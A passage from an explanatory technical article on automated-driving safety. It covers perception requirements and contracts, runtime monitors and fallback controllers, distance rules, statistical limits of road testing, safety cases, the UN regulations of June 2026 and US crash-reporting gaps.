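| The checker allows for an average driver, and this one is holding a tablet | The time budget covers slow drivers, and the checker uses the cabin camera |

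No component in this table is broken, so a search for faults alone could miss every row. The requirements also affect components that seem to have little to do with handovers. In 10 seconds the car travels 250 metres. If the camera can detect lane lines only 80 metres ahead, the car has to use other means, such as the map and the vehicle in front, to stay in its lane for the remaining 170 metres. The 10 seconds therefore depend on how accurate localization is.

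Some requirements conflict. If the checker never waits for the lines to return, it will send more unnecessary requests, and drivers may start to ignore them.

A full analysis would do the same for the driver. Wang and colleagues point out that long periods of automated driving with little to do can make people sleepier and less ready, so one scenario should be a takeover request after a long, dull drive. A simulator test that issues the request within the first minute would not expose that problem.

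The results of STPA depend on the analysts' imagination. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for its last step, partly because beginners get stuck there and partly to help reviewers find gaps. STPA also doesn't produce probabilities, so a team needs numbers from another source to decide how good each component has to be.

### From stopping distance to detection range

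Those numbers can often come from simple physics. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and must stop for a stationary vehicle in its lane. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes 75 metres (30² / (2 × 6)). If half a second passes between detection and full braking, the car covers another 15 metres, so it must detect the obstacle from at least 90 metres away.

If the camera can detect vehicles from 150 metres, perception has 60 metres in which to detect one. That is 2 seconds, or 20 frames at 10 frames per second, and much less on a wet road.

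| | Dry road, braking at 6 m/s² | Wet road, braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Braking distance | 75 m | 112.5 m |
| Distance covered during the delay | 15 m | 15 m |
| Distance left for detection | 60 m | 22.5 m |
| Time left for detection | 2 s | 0.75 s |
| Complete frames | 20 | 7 |

Suppose the detector misses a stopped vehicle in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all 20 frames on a dry road is 0.1²⁰, which is small enough to ignore. The chance of missing all 7 frames on a wet road is still only 1 in 10 million.

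But successive frames are almost identical. If the detector fails to recognise an overturned lorry in one frame, it will probably fail in the next one too, because the lorry is still overturned. If it misses the lorry in every frame, 20 frames are no better than one. The share of objects it never detects is therefore what matters, and the share of frames it gets wrong is a poor guide to that.

Developers who set a requirement for average accuracy can therefore choose the more dangerous detector. In this comparison, 1 in 1,000 stopped vehicles is of an unusual kind.

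| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Frames missed, ordinary vehicles | 10%, independently | 20%, independently |
| Frames missed, unusual vehicles | All | 20%, independently |
| Average accuracy per frame | 89.9% | 80% |
| Vehicles missed in all 20 frames | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100 trillion |

A would meet a requirement of 85% average accuracy, and B would not. Real detectors fall between complete independence and complete dependence, and only tests with many different objects can show where.

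A better requirement starts from the acceptable number of crashes. If the car meets a stopped vehicle in its lane once every 10,000 km, and the team accepts one crash from this cause every 100 million km, then perception may miss at most 1 such vehicle in 10,000. The team can write the result as a contract, which states what a component guarantees as long as certain assumptions hold:

- **Assumptions:** the road is dry, the car travels at no more than 30 metres per second, the sensors are clean, and full braking begins within 0.5 seconds of a detection.
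- **Guarantee:** perception reports a stationary vehicle in the car's lane before it is 90 metres away, for all but 1 vehicle in 10,000, with unusual vehicles included in their real proportion.

Czarnecki and Salay similarly recommend specifying range, timing and limits on uncertainty for each driving scenario, and defining what must be detected. Without that definition, teams might disagree about whether a detached trailer counts as a vehicle.

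The contract is much harder to test than average performance. To show with 95% confidence that perception misses fewer than 1 vehicle in 10,000, a team needs to test it on about 30,000 different vehicles with no misses, counting multiple frames of the same vehicle as one.

### Linking single frames to crashes

Engineers report a detector's errors per image, while the safety team sets limits on crashes. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, found little to connect the two. They cite an earlier framework whose examples included a limit on crashes per million miles and a detector that identified traffic lights in 87% of images, but which did not show how the detection rate affected the crash rate.

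Their own template divides the risk among "hazardous misperception patterns". Each pattern pairs a driving situation with a series of perception errors that could cause a crash in it. For every pattern, the team multiplies three quantities:

crash rate = how often the situation arises × how often the errors occur in it × how often those errors lead to a crash

To estimate how often the detector makes errors, the team divides each situation by conditions that affect perception, such as rain or crowding, and tests the detector frame by frame in each. Only relevant errors count, so missing a car parked behind the vehicle does not affect the score. The team then adds up the results and includes an allowance for situations that nobody listed. The total must stay within the risk that the safety team has allotted to the component.

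The researchers worked through one pattern, a stopped car ahead, for a published lidar detector. The car drove at up to 40 km/h in clear summer weather, and the lidar supplied 10 frames a second. From physics and simulation, they calculated that a crash would happen only if the car stopped braking for about half a second, or 5 frames, at the worst moment. The software that tracks objects dropped a vehicle only after 9 consecutive misses. For a crash to happen, the detector therefore had to miss the stopped car in at least 14 of the 55 frames of the longest approach.

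| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which the detector missed it | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit, allowing for sample size | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames, at that limit | 1.15 in 100,000 | 206 in 100,000 |
| Maximum share of driving | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the risk per approach | 1.1 in 100,000 | 8.9 in 100,000 |

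Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of the calculated risk, although the detector did slightly better in them. This is because the researchers had only 67 crowded test frames and had to allow for a true miss rate much higher than the 4.5% they measured. With as many crowded frames as ordinary ones and the same measured miss rate, the total risk would fall by a factor of more than eight. A team can therefore use the template to decide which data to collect next.

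The final figure is 2.2 crashes per 10 million frames, or about one crash every 5,000 km for a car travelling at 40 km/h, which covers 1.11 metres per frame. The assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, including a stopped car every 500 metres and a crash every time the detector missed 14 frames. The figure is an upper limit for a demonstration, and the true rate could be far lower.

It could also be higher, because the calculation treats misses as independent. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that this is wrong for unusual cars, where one miss probably means the detector will miss the car in all later frames as well. If the detector always missed 1 stopped car in 1,000, that alone would add a risk of 100 in 100,000 per approach, ten times the calculated total. Salay and colleagues propose separate calculations for typical and unusual cars.

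The template also assumes that every other component works as designed, and its allowance for unlisted situations is hard to estimate. The researchers suggest using a US list of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. But those crashes involved human drivers, and automated cars may crash in other ways. The template's practical advantage is that developers who retrain a detector need to repeat only the frame tests, and the rest of the calculation updates from the results.

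### Computing what perception must get right

Păsăreanu and colleagues computed, without estimating probabilities, the weakest assumption about the position estimates that would keep their self-steering aeroplane safe. To be safe, the aeroplane had to stay within 8 metres of the taxiway's centre line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

They divided position and heading into left, centre and right, giving nine possible estimates, and worked out which estimates the aeroplane could tolerate for each actual position and heading. If the aeroplane is on the right and pointing right, for example, three of the nine are safe. One of these is "in the centre and pointing right", which is wrong but leads to the same command as the correct estimate, to turn left. The network therefore needs to be accurate only where an error would make the steering worse. An industrial partner is using such results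 to help write requirements for the network.

The computed assumption was small enough to inspect. With nine possible estimates, the model of the controller and aeroplane had 99 states and the assumption had 7. With 303 estimates, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301. The computation for the larger case took 82 seconds on a laptop.

The researchers also used 11,108 images to measure how often a network's estimates were right. It identified a central position 96% of the time but a position on the right only 60% of the time. When the aeroplane was pointing right, the network recognised this 52% of the time. If most of the images came from the centre line, the average accuracy would hide the network's weakness in the positions where the aeroplane most needs to steer.

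The method is much harder to apply to a car, because a car's perception system reports many objects, each with a position and speed, and so has far more than 303 possible outputs. The researchers suggest grouping outputs that lead to the same decision, but they have demonstrated the method only on this simplified aeroplane.

### Detecting a broken assumption on the road

Nobody can prove that a perception network always meets its contract, so the car needs safeguards for when it does not. There are several kinds, and each misses different failures.

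| Safeguard | What it catches | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor for unfamiliar inputs | Weather or scenery missing from the training data | A small, strange object in a familiar scene |
| Simple backup controller | A planner that drives towards a known obstacle | An obstacle that perception never reported |
| Distance rules | Following too closely or pulling into a small gap | Road users who break the rule's assumptions |
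| Different kinds of sensor | A weakness of one kind, such as a dazzled camera | A cause that affects all of them |

A runtime monitor is a separate check that runs alongside a component during driving and triggers a safer action when a limit is crossed. Păsăreanu and colleagues turned their computed assumption into a runtime monitor. The aeroplane's true position is not available to the monitor, because that is what the network estimates, so they computed a stricter version of the assumption that uses only the estimates. The monitor aborts the run as soon as the sequence of estimates violates this stricter version. Using a model-checking program, they confirmed that the modelled aeroplane always stayed within its limits with the monitor on.

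The drawback was that runs were often aborted. The chance of an abort approached 100% as runs got longer, although it rose more slowly with a more accurate network. A car that behaved like this would be useless for long journeys, even though it would be safe in theory.

The guarantee also holds only for the model, in which the aeroplane goes exactly where the controller steers it. The modelled aeroplane starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead. As long as the network keeps estimating that position and heading, the controller steers straight, the modelled aeroplane stays in the centre, and the monitor accepts the estimate. A crosswind could therefore push a real aeroplane off the taxiway while a faulty network repeated the same estimate, without ever tripping the monitor. Adding wind to the model would fix this, but it would make the assumption stricter and aborts more frequent.

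Other monitors check the input. Czarnecki and Salay describe one that learns to compress and rebuild the images used in training. If it rebuilds a new image badly, the scene is probably unlike the training data. The monitor could detect fog or an unfamiliar landscape this way, but it is less likely to detect a mattress on an ordinary motorway, because it can rebuild nearly all of that image well. A monitor trained on the same data as the detector can also fail on the same cases.

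Even rare false alarms add up, because a monitor that checks 10 times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the car brakes or issues a takeover request for no reason every 28 hours of driving, or about once a month for someone who drives an hour a day. Requiring three alarms in a row would remove most random errors, but it would delay the response by 0.2 seconds, in which a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 6 metres. Uber's engineers chose a one-second delay for a similar reason.

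### A simple controller in reserve

A monitor also needs something safer to switch to. In an arrangement called Simplex, a complex controller normally drives while a much simpler one, which engineers can analyse completely, stands by. A switching component checks whether the simple controller could still bring the car to safety, and gives it control before that becomes impossible. The complex controller can then be a neural network that nobody can verify, as long as the switch and the simple controller are correct.

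The switch must act early enough for the simple controller to stop the car. Suppose that controller can only brake in its lane, with the same performance as in the earlier example. At 30 metres per second, it needs 90 metres to stop. If the switch checks every 0.1 seconds, the car can travel 3 metres between checks, so the switch has to act when the obstacle is 93 metres away. If engineers reduce this distance to 80 metres to avoid unnecessary braking, the car has 65 metres left after the delay and hits the obstacle at about 39 km/h (√(30² − 2 × 6 × 65) = 11 metres per second).

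Simplex protects against a bad plan better than against bad perception. If both controllers use the same list of objects, neither can respond to an obstacle missing from it. A simple controller may also be unable to do what the situation requires. For example, one that can only brake cannot move into a free lane when a lorry close behind makes braking dangerous. The fallback manoeuvres described earlier have the same limits.

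### Rules for keeping a safe distance

Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and automated driving systems, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its best-known rule sets a minimum gap to the vehicle in front. If that vehicle brakes as hard as it can, the car behind must still be able to stop in time:

minimum gap = distance covered before braking + own braking distance − braking distance of the vehicle in front

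Suppose the car travels at 30 metres per second and the vehicle in front at 20. The car continues at constant speed for half a second, then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, while the vehicle in front can brake at up to 8. The car travels 15 metres before braking and 75 metres while braking, and the vehicle in front travels 25 metres if it brakes as hard as it can. The minimum gap is therefore 15 + 75 − 25 = 65 metres. A checker can apply this formula to the output of any planner, learned or hand-written, and reject a plan that leaves too small a gap.

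Fan and colleagues' simulated car used a version without the delay. They proved that their controller would never break the clearance rule or hit anything if perception was perfect and the car started safely. The proof also assumes that each object's maximum braking is known and that the same objects stay ahead from one moment to the next, so it does not cover a vehicle that cuts in.

That second assumption can fail in real traffic. If the vehicle in front runs into a stopped lorry, it stops almost at once instead of taking 25 metres. The automated car then has 65 metres to stop but needs 90, so it hits the wreck at about 62 km/h. Leaving the full 90 metres would prevent this, but other drivers would keep moving into such a large gap. RSS defines which risks a careful driver has to guard against, and that definition depends on numbers that somebody has to choose.

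The rule also depends on perception, because it requires no gap to a vehicle that is missing from the list of detected objects. In the densest fog that Fan and colleagues tested, even the detector trained to follow rules was right for only 28% of the objects those rules covered.

### Sensors that fail in different ways

Most of these safeguards are therefore weak when the detector misses an object, and the most direct remedy is a different kind of sensor. A camera-based detector usually has to recognise what an object is, whereas lidar can detect something solid on the road without recognising it. Lidar could therefore detect the overturned lorry that the camera-based detector misses in all 20 frames. This would help only if a lidar detection could trigger braking without confirmation from the camera, which a radar detection in the Mach-E cannot do.

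A single cause, such as heavy spray, can still make both sensors fail. Lidar also has trouble detecting some things, such as dark surfaces that reflect little light and objects too low to stand out from the road.

### Drivers with few interfaces

All these methods need an output in the software that a requirement can apply to. An end-to-end network that turns camera images into a trajectory may have no output for "stopped vehicle, 150 metres ahead", so nobody can check directly whether it detects one in time. Designers can still set a requirement for the trajectory, such as that it must end before any stopped vehicle. This covers perception and planning together, but designers cannot tell from a failed test which of them went wrong.

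Takeover requests are a particular difficulty. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists reasons a human may have to take over, including bad weather, roadworks, missed lane boundaries and faults in software or hardware. In the hypothetical Level 3 car, perception passes its confidence in the lane lines to the domain checker. A network that never represents lane lines explicitly has no such confidence value to pass on, so its designers have to train it to detect when it reaches its limits or build a separate component to do so.

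The case for end-to-end driving is that interfaces between components can cause failures, as they did in Uber's car in Tempe. Written requirements can also leave out something important. A team that specifies stationary vehicles may not think of a fallen tree, whereas a network trained on the whole driving task might learn to slow down for any strange object in its path, even one it cannot classify.

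That is a good argument for end-to-end learning, but it does not show that the network can work without a check. In the tests described earlier, recent driving models often failed to plan around obstacles that a detector could find, and steering Alpamayo 1.5's plans away from a known obstacle prevented most of the collisions. A separate layer could do something similar on the road, though it would have to find the obstacle itself.

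A separate layer has a much narrower job than the network it checks. It has to detect solid objects in the planned path and work out whether the car can stop, but it does not need to read a police officer's gestures or guess whether a cyclist will turn. A team can write and test a contract for that narrower job. If the layer uses different sensors and software from the network, it is also less likely to fail at the same time.

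For a car without a supervising driver, the evidence so far favours having a simple checker that intervenes only when the car is about to hit something solid. Supporters of end-to-end systems can object that a simple checker will often be wrong when it disagrees with a more capable network. It might brake for steam from a drain, or stop the car from crossing a solid line to get round a crash. This objection is strong against a checker that enforces every traffic rule, but much weaker against one that only prevents imminent collisions.

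Waymo's design, described earlier, includes such a layer. Wayve and Tesla each train a single network for the whole driving task. In customers' Teslas, the supervising driver provides the separate check, with all the weaknesses of human supervision, but nobody inside Tesla's Cybercab can do so.

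## Testing the whole system and arguing that it is safe

Components that each meet their contracts can still make an unsafe car, so a manufacturer has to test the complete car with real people in it. The manufacturer also has to explain why a limited number of tests justifies putting thousands of cars on the road.

### What to test together

| What to combine | Why separate tests miss the problem | Example of a test |
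|---|---|---|
| Handovers and ordinary drivers | Professional test drivers know the modes and expect the request | Lend the car to ordinary drivers, then issue their first takeover request late in a long, dull trip |
| Functions active at the same time | Each function may pass only while the others are off | Trigger emergency braking while lane centering steers through a bend |
| Degraded sensors and the rest of the car | A perception score does not show how the car copes with poor data | Put mud on one camera and check whether the car slows and asks for help in time |
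| New software and existing owners | Earlier results describe the old software | Repeat the handover and fallback tests with drivers who learned the old version |

A software update can change drivers' behavior as well as the car's. If an update cuts takeover requests from one a week to one a year, drivers get less practice, and practice made takeovers about a second faster in the meta-analysis described earlier. The team should therefore repeat the handover tests even if it has not changed the handover software.

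Ten conditions that are each present or absent, such as darkness, rain or a phone in the driver's hand, have 1,024 combinations (2¹⁰). Six well-chosen tests can cover every pair of conditions, with both present, both absent, and each present without the other. But the San Antonio crash involved at least four conditions: darkness, a speed above 65 mph, a stationary vehicle and a driver glancing at a screen. Tests that cover only pairs could easily miss that combination. Covering every combination of four conditions takes at least 16 tests, and each test that involves a handover needs many drivers.

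### Simulation, track and road

| | Simulation | Test track | Public road |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can show | How the software responds to thousands of variations of a scene, including deadly ones | How real sensors, brakes and drivers perform in a chosen scene | Which situations arise, and how owners behave after months of use |
| What it cannot show | The effect of anything the model leaves out | Rare events and natural traffic | The same dangerous scene twice, or on demand |
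| Use in testing a late takeover request | Vary the delay, the speed and the traffic | Give real drivers a late request in front of a soft obstacle | Measure how often requests come late |

A simulator is useful only if its results match reality. Engineers can check its parts separately, comparing simulated stopping distances with measured ones, simulated sensor data with recordings, and simulated drivers with people in handover experiments. They should then write down its predictions for a set of track tests before anyone runs them.

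Overall agreement between simulator and track results can be misleading. In a hypothetical comparison, a team runs 100 scenarios both in a simulator and on a track, and the car hits a soft target in 6 of the track runs. The simulator predicts 2 of those 6 collisions and also predicts one that did not happen. The two methods agree in 95 scenarios, but a simulator that never predicted a collision would have agreed in 94. The 4 collisions that the simulator missed matter more than the overall agreement.

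Good agreement on a dry track is also not evidence of good agreement on a wet one. Developers should avoid testing a planner only in the simulator they trained it in. In the test by Gao and colleagues, the two planners trained in the simulator did far better than the others.

### The miles needed to show a low death rate

Road testing could in principle settle the matter without a simulator. Suppose fatal crashes happen independently, at a constant average rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *m* miles without one is then e^(−*rm*). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*, a team needs enough miles to bring that chance down to 5%:

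*m* = −ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

In 2025, 1.10 people died per 100 million vehicle miles on US roads, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). Using that figure for *r* gives about 273 million miles without a fatal crash. A hundred test cars that each covered 50,000 miles a year would need 55 years to drive that far.

The required mileage also rises as the death rate falls. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the requirement to 303 million miles, though one quarter may not represent a whole year. Both rates count deaths, and some crashes kill several people, so the rate of fatal crashes is lower and the mileage needed is higher. If the average fatal crash killed 1.1 people, the mileage required at the 2025 rate would be 300 million miles.

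Even a car that is safer than human drivers can easily fail this test.

| Car's true fatal crash rate, compared with *r* | Chance of 273 million miles without a fatal crash |
|---|---|
| The same | 5% |
| Half | 22% |
| One fifth | 55% |
| One tenth | 74% |

The team can still use its evidence after a fatal crash, but it needs more miles. It needs 4.74/*r*, or 431 million miles, with one fatal crash and 6.30/*r*, or 572 million, with two.

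The same method shows that Ford's 500 million miles with BlueCruise are not enough to establish that the system is safer than ordinary driving. By December 2025, Ford had reported three fatal crashes involving its Level 2 systems, according to the NTSB. If all three happened within those miles and there were no others, the true fatal crash rate could still be as high as 1.55 per 100 million miles at 95% confidence (7.75/500 million). That is above the national death rate, even though drivers use BlueCruise on motorways, which are safer than other roads.

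### When old miles stop counting

The formula assumes that the crash rate stays the same. Suppose a fleet drives 273 million miles without a fatal crash, receives an update, and then drives another 20 million miles without one. The new miles alone show only that the rate is below 15 per 100 million miles (3/20 million), which is nearly 14 times the national figure. To count the old miles as well, the manufacturer has to use tests to show that the update did not make the car more dangerous.

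A new city raises the same problem. If 5% of the fleet's first 273 million miles were in snow, it has driven only 13.7 million miles in snow, enough to show a rate below 22 per 100 million miles in those conditions. New drivers also raise this problem, at least at Levels 2 and 3, because later owners may know less about the car than the early buyers who drove the first miles.

Teams can get answers sooner by counting events that are more common than deaths, such as injury crashes. If injury crashes happened once every million miles, 3 million miles without one would show a lower rate. But a car could avoid most low-speed collisions and still hit stopped vehicles at 75 mph, so fewer injuries would not guarantee fewer deaths.

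Near misses are more common still. The European Commission tested two warning signs, distance to the vehicle ahead and time to collision, on data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, distance scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. However, the data came from human drivers.

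### One branch of a safety case

Since mileage cannot show whether a car is safe before it goes on sale, manufacturers need another way to combine their evidence. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes a safety case as a "structured, evidence-based argument" that the vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. To build one, manufacturers divide a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to test.

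The invented Level 3 car from earlier can illustrate one branch. It drives at 90 km/h and should give its driver 10 seconds to take over. The claim is that a late takeover request, one made with less than 10 seconds left, does not lead to a crash. The accepted limit is 2 crashes from this cause per million takeover requests.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 request in 1,000 is late | Time left at each request in road tests; simulated faults | Road logs omit cases where no request came at all |
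| After a late request, the car can stop in its lane before it reaches its limit | Braking tests on a track, with different amounts of time left | The fault that delayed the request may also affect the stop |
| The car keeps control until the driver is attentive and steering well | Late requests to ordinary drivers, some holding phones | Drivers in a test expect something to happen |
| Traffic behind does not hit the slowing car | Simulation based on recorded traffic | Simulated drivers may react too well |

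If all four sub-claims hold, either a driver who is ready takes over or the car stops safely. The car can stop safely only if the takeover request comes early enough. At 90 km/h, it needs about 91 metres to stop: 12.5 metres in the half second before it brakes, then 78 metres while braking at 4 metres per second squared. With 4 seconds left it has 100 metres and can stop, but with 3 seconds left it has only 75. The safety case therefore has to include evidence that requests never come that late, or the car has to be allowed to brake harder.

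This is also the weakest part of the argument. Suppose tests suggest that the stop fails after 1 late request in 1,000. A million requests would then produce 1,000 late ones and one crash, which is within the limit. But a request can be late because perception still reports lane lines after they have ended, and the car would then follow the same nonexistent lines while stopping. If this happens in 2% of late requests and always leads to a crash, a million requests would produce about 21 crashes instead of one.

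The team has to feed false lane lines to the complete car and see where it stops, because more track tests with perception working normally would not reveal the mistake. If the car leaves its lane, it needs a second way of finding the lane, such as using lidar to detect the road edge.

### Objections to safety cases

A team writing a safety case starts from the conclusion that the car is safe and looks for evidence to support it, which invites confirmation bias. Suppose an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck. If the team tries 20 independent versions of the test, the system has a 64% chance of passing at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰), and the team might report only the passes in the safety case.

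Manufacturers also write safety cases to get permission to sell their vehicles. This gives them an incentive to write a document that satisfies the reviewer, whether or not writing it helped anyone find a hazard. A reviewer with a few weeks to read thousands of pages may be unable to tell whether it did.

Fixed tests have a similar weakness, because manufacturers can design for them. The Mach-E's emergency braking tests, for example, only covered speeds well below 80 mph, its maximum hands-free speed. In a safety case for hands-free driving, the manufacturer would have had to state what would stop the car at that speed, and a reviewer could have asked for the evidence.

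Manufacturers can reduce confirmation bias by setting the pass criteria before testing, reporting every test, and paying a separate team to look for ways each sub-claim could be false. They can also commit to checking the assumptions after release. In the example, if a fleet recorded 5 late requests per 1,000, the first sub-claim would be wrong, and the manufacturer would have to revise the case or restrict the system. These remedies work only if the reviewer has the expertise and data to find the gaps and the power to refuse approval.

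### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two regulations with the same technical requirements for automated driving systems, which perform the entire driving task. UN Regulation 185 allows countries to recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is meant for countries to put into their own law, including countries such as the United States where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

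Both regulations rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, as a co-chair of the drafting group explained in a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The table draws on summaries by UN News and by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, in *The UN GTR for ADS*.

| Subject | What the regulations require |
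|---|---|
| Safety management | An audited system that covers the automated driving system's whole life |
| Testing | Simulation, track and road tests, in test environments that meet credibility criteria |
| Safety case | Evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent human |
| Interaction with users | A check that the user is ready before the car hands over; a "mitigated risk condition", or controlled stop, if nobody responds |
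| After release | Continuous monitoring and reporting, and a device that stores safety-relevant data |

The standard of a "competent and careful" human driver can be interpreted in different ways. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they apply it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). They could compare the car with a model of a reference driver or assess its behaviour directly. Two manufacturers might therefore use different benchmarks, and the authority would have to judge the benchmark as well as the result.

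Countries are already proposing changes to the handover rules. In autumn 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the ETSC suggested several, as GlobalAutoRegs reports:

- If too little time remains for a handover, the car should go straight to its fallback.
- The car should reduce its control gradually, and be able to take back full control if the driver is not driving safely.
- Before the car lets go, the driver should have shown an appropriate response and be in a position to operate the controls.

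The first change would address the late request in the safety case above, because the car would no longer start a handover that the driver had no time to complete. Japan has separately proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. It is concerned that investigators may be unable to reproduce such a system's decisions or find the cause of a crash.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Under the formal notice, United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted and enters into force unless more than one fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July 2026. The earliest date is therefore about 30 January 2027, although UN News reported in June that the regulation would take effect in about a month. Guidance on how to apply both regulations could follow in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*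 (2026).

Twelve parties, including China, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States, voted for the global technical regulation, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). A vote in favour does not change national law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party should start its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and can notify the UN in writing if it concludes that it cannot do so.

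China told the drafting group that its national regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until at least July 2027. The updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases and user interface design.

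### What US crash reports capture

Once cars are on the road, crash reports can show whether a safety case was right. NHTSA requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current rules.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
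|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a struck pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within 5 days of learning of it | Report within 5 days of learning of it |
| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the above | No report | Report within 5 days of learning of it |
| Property damage only | No report | Monthly report if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

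Because of the 30-second window, a crash still counts if the driver took over 10 seconds before it. NHTSA keeps the window partly to allow for the time a handover takes and for possible mode confusion.

The reports leave out near misses and the number of miles driven. NHTSA says the reporting system gives early warning of possible defects but does not support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency can ask a manufacturer for mileage during an investigation.

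From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes, about 85% of the industry's total. The next highest manufacturer reported 99, and Ford reported 35. Much of the difference comes from how companies learn about crashes. Tesla's cars automatically send the company crash data, which was the source of 83% of its reports. Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB asked about it.

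Automatic reporting does not explain the whole gap. Without the reports based on data from its cars, Tesla would still have about 415 reports, four times as many as the next manufacturer. Tesla owners may use Level 2 far more, or crash more often while using it, but these explanations can't be told apart without mileage data. Since Level 2 is also common in other manufacturers' new cars, the NTSB concludes that the industry probably underreports crashes.

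AutoGuide's later article *Tesla Hits a New Record for Autopilot and FSD Crashes* gives 3,763 Tesla crashes, still about 85% of the total, with a record 207 in May 2026. Even at 207 crashes a month, five months would not account for the increase since December, so the two counts probably differ in method as well as date. Electrek, which made a similar count by merging NHTSA's current and archived files, notes that Tesla redacts nearly all details of what happened.

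Tesla's own total may also be too low. Senator Markey's office points out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the data, so the missing reports may include some of the worst crashes.

### What the cars did not record

A report is of limited use if the car stored too little data to explain the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power kept the BlueCruise module from saving data in the San Antonio crash, but police video showed the car's hazard lights still flashing. A separate programme that sends driving data to Ford stopped 5 minutes and 30 seconds before impact. In the Philadelphia crash, the same programme recorded none of the trip.

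Investigators needed Ford's help and a special tool from a supplier to read the data that existed. Without that help and the tool, neither the police nor the NTSB could have established that BlueCruise was on.

US law does not require cars to record automation data. In 2024 NHTSA extended the period that crash recorders must cover from 5 to 20 seconds, but they still don't have to record data on driver assistance. The NTSB had asked for such data in 2017. NHTSA planned to consider adding them, then dropped the plan in 2025. The NTSB now wants every new Level 2 car to record when the system was available, when it was on, when it would not switch on, what alerts it gave and which safety functions had faults. It also wants these cars to notify the manufacturer automatically of any crash that NHTSA's rules cover.

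The European Union requires more. Since July 2022 for new models and July 2024 for all new cars, recorders must store the status of safety and accident-avoidance systems. The rules do not name Level 2, but the NTSB notes that they cover emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and automatic steering. Together, these records show whether a Level 2 system was on. A new UN working group is due to meet for the first time on 30 November 2026. It is to draft recorder rules for automated vehicles and consider how to make the data survive a fire and how to trigger recording more reliably.
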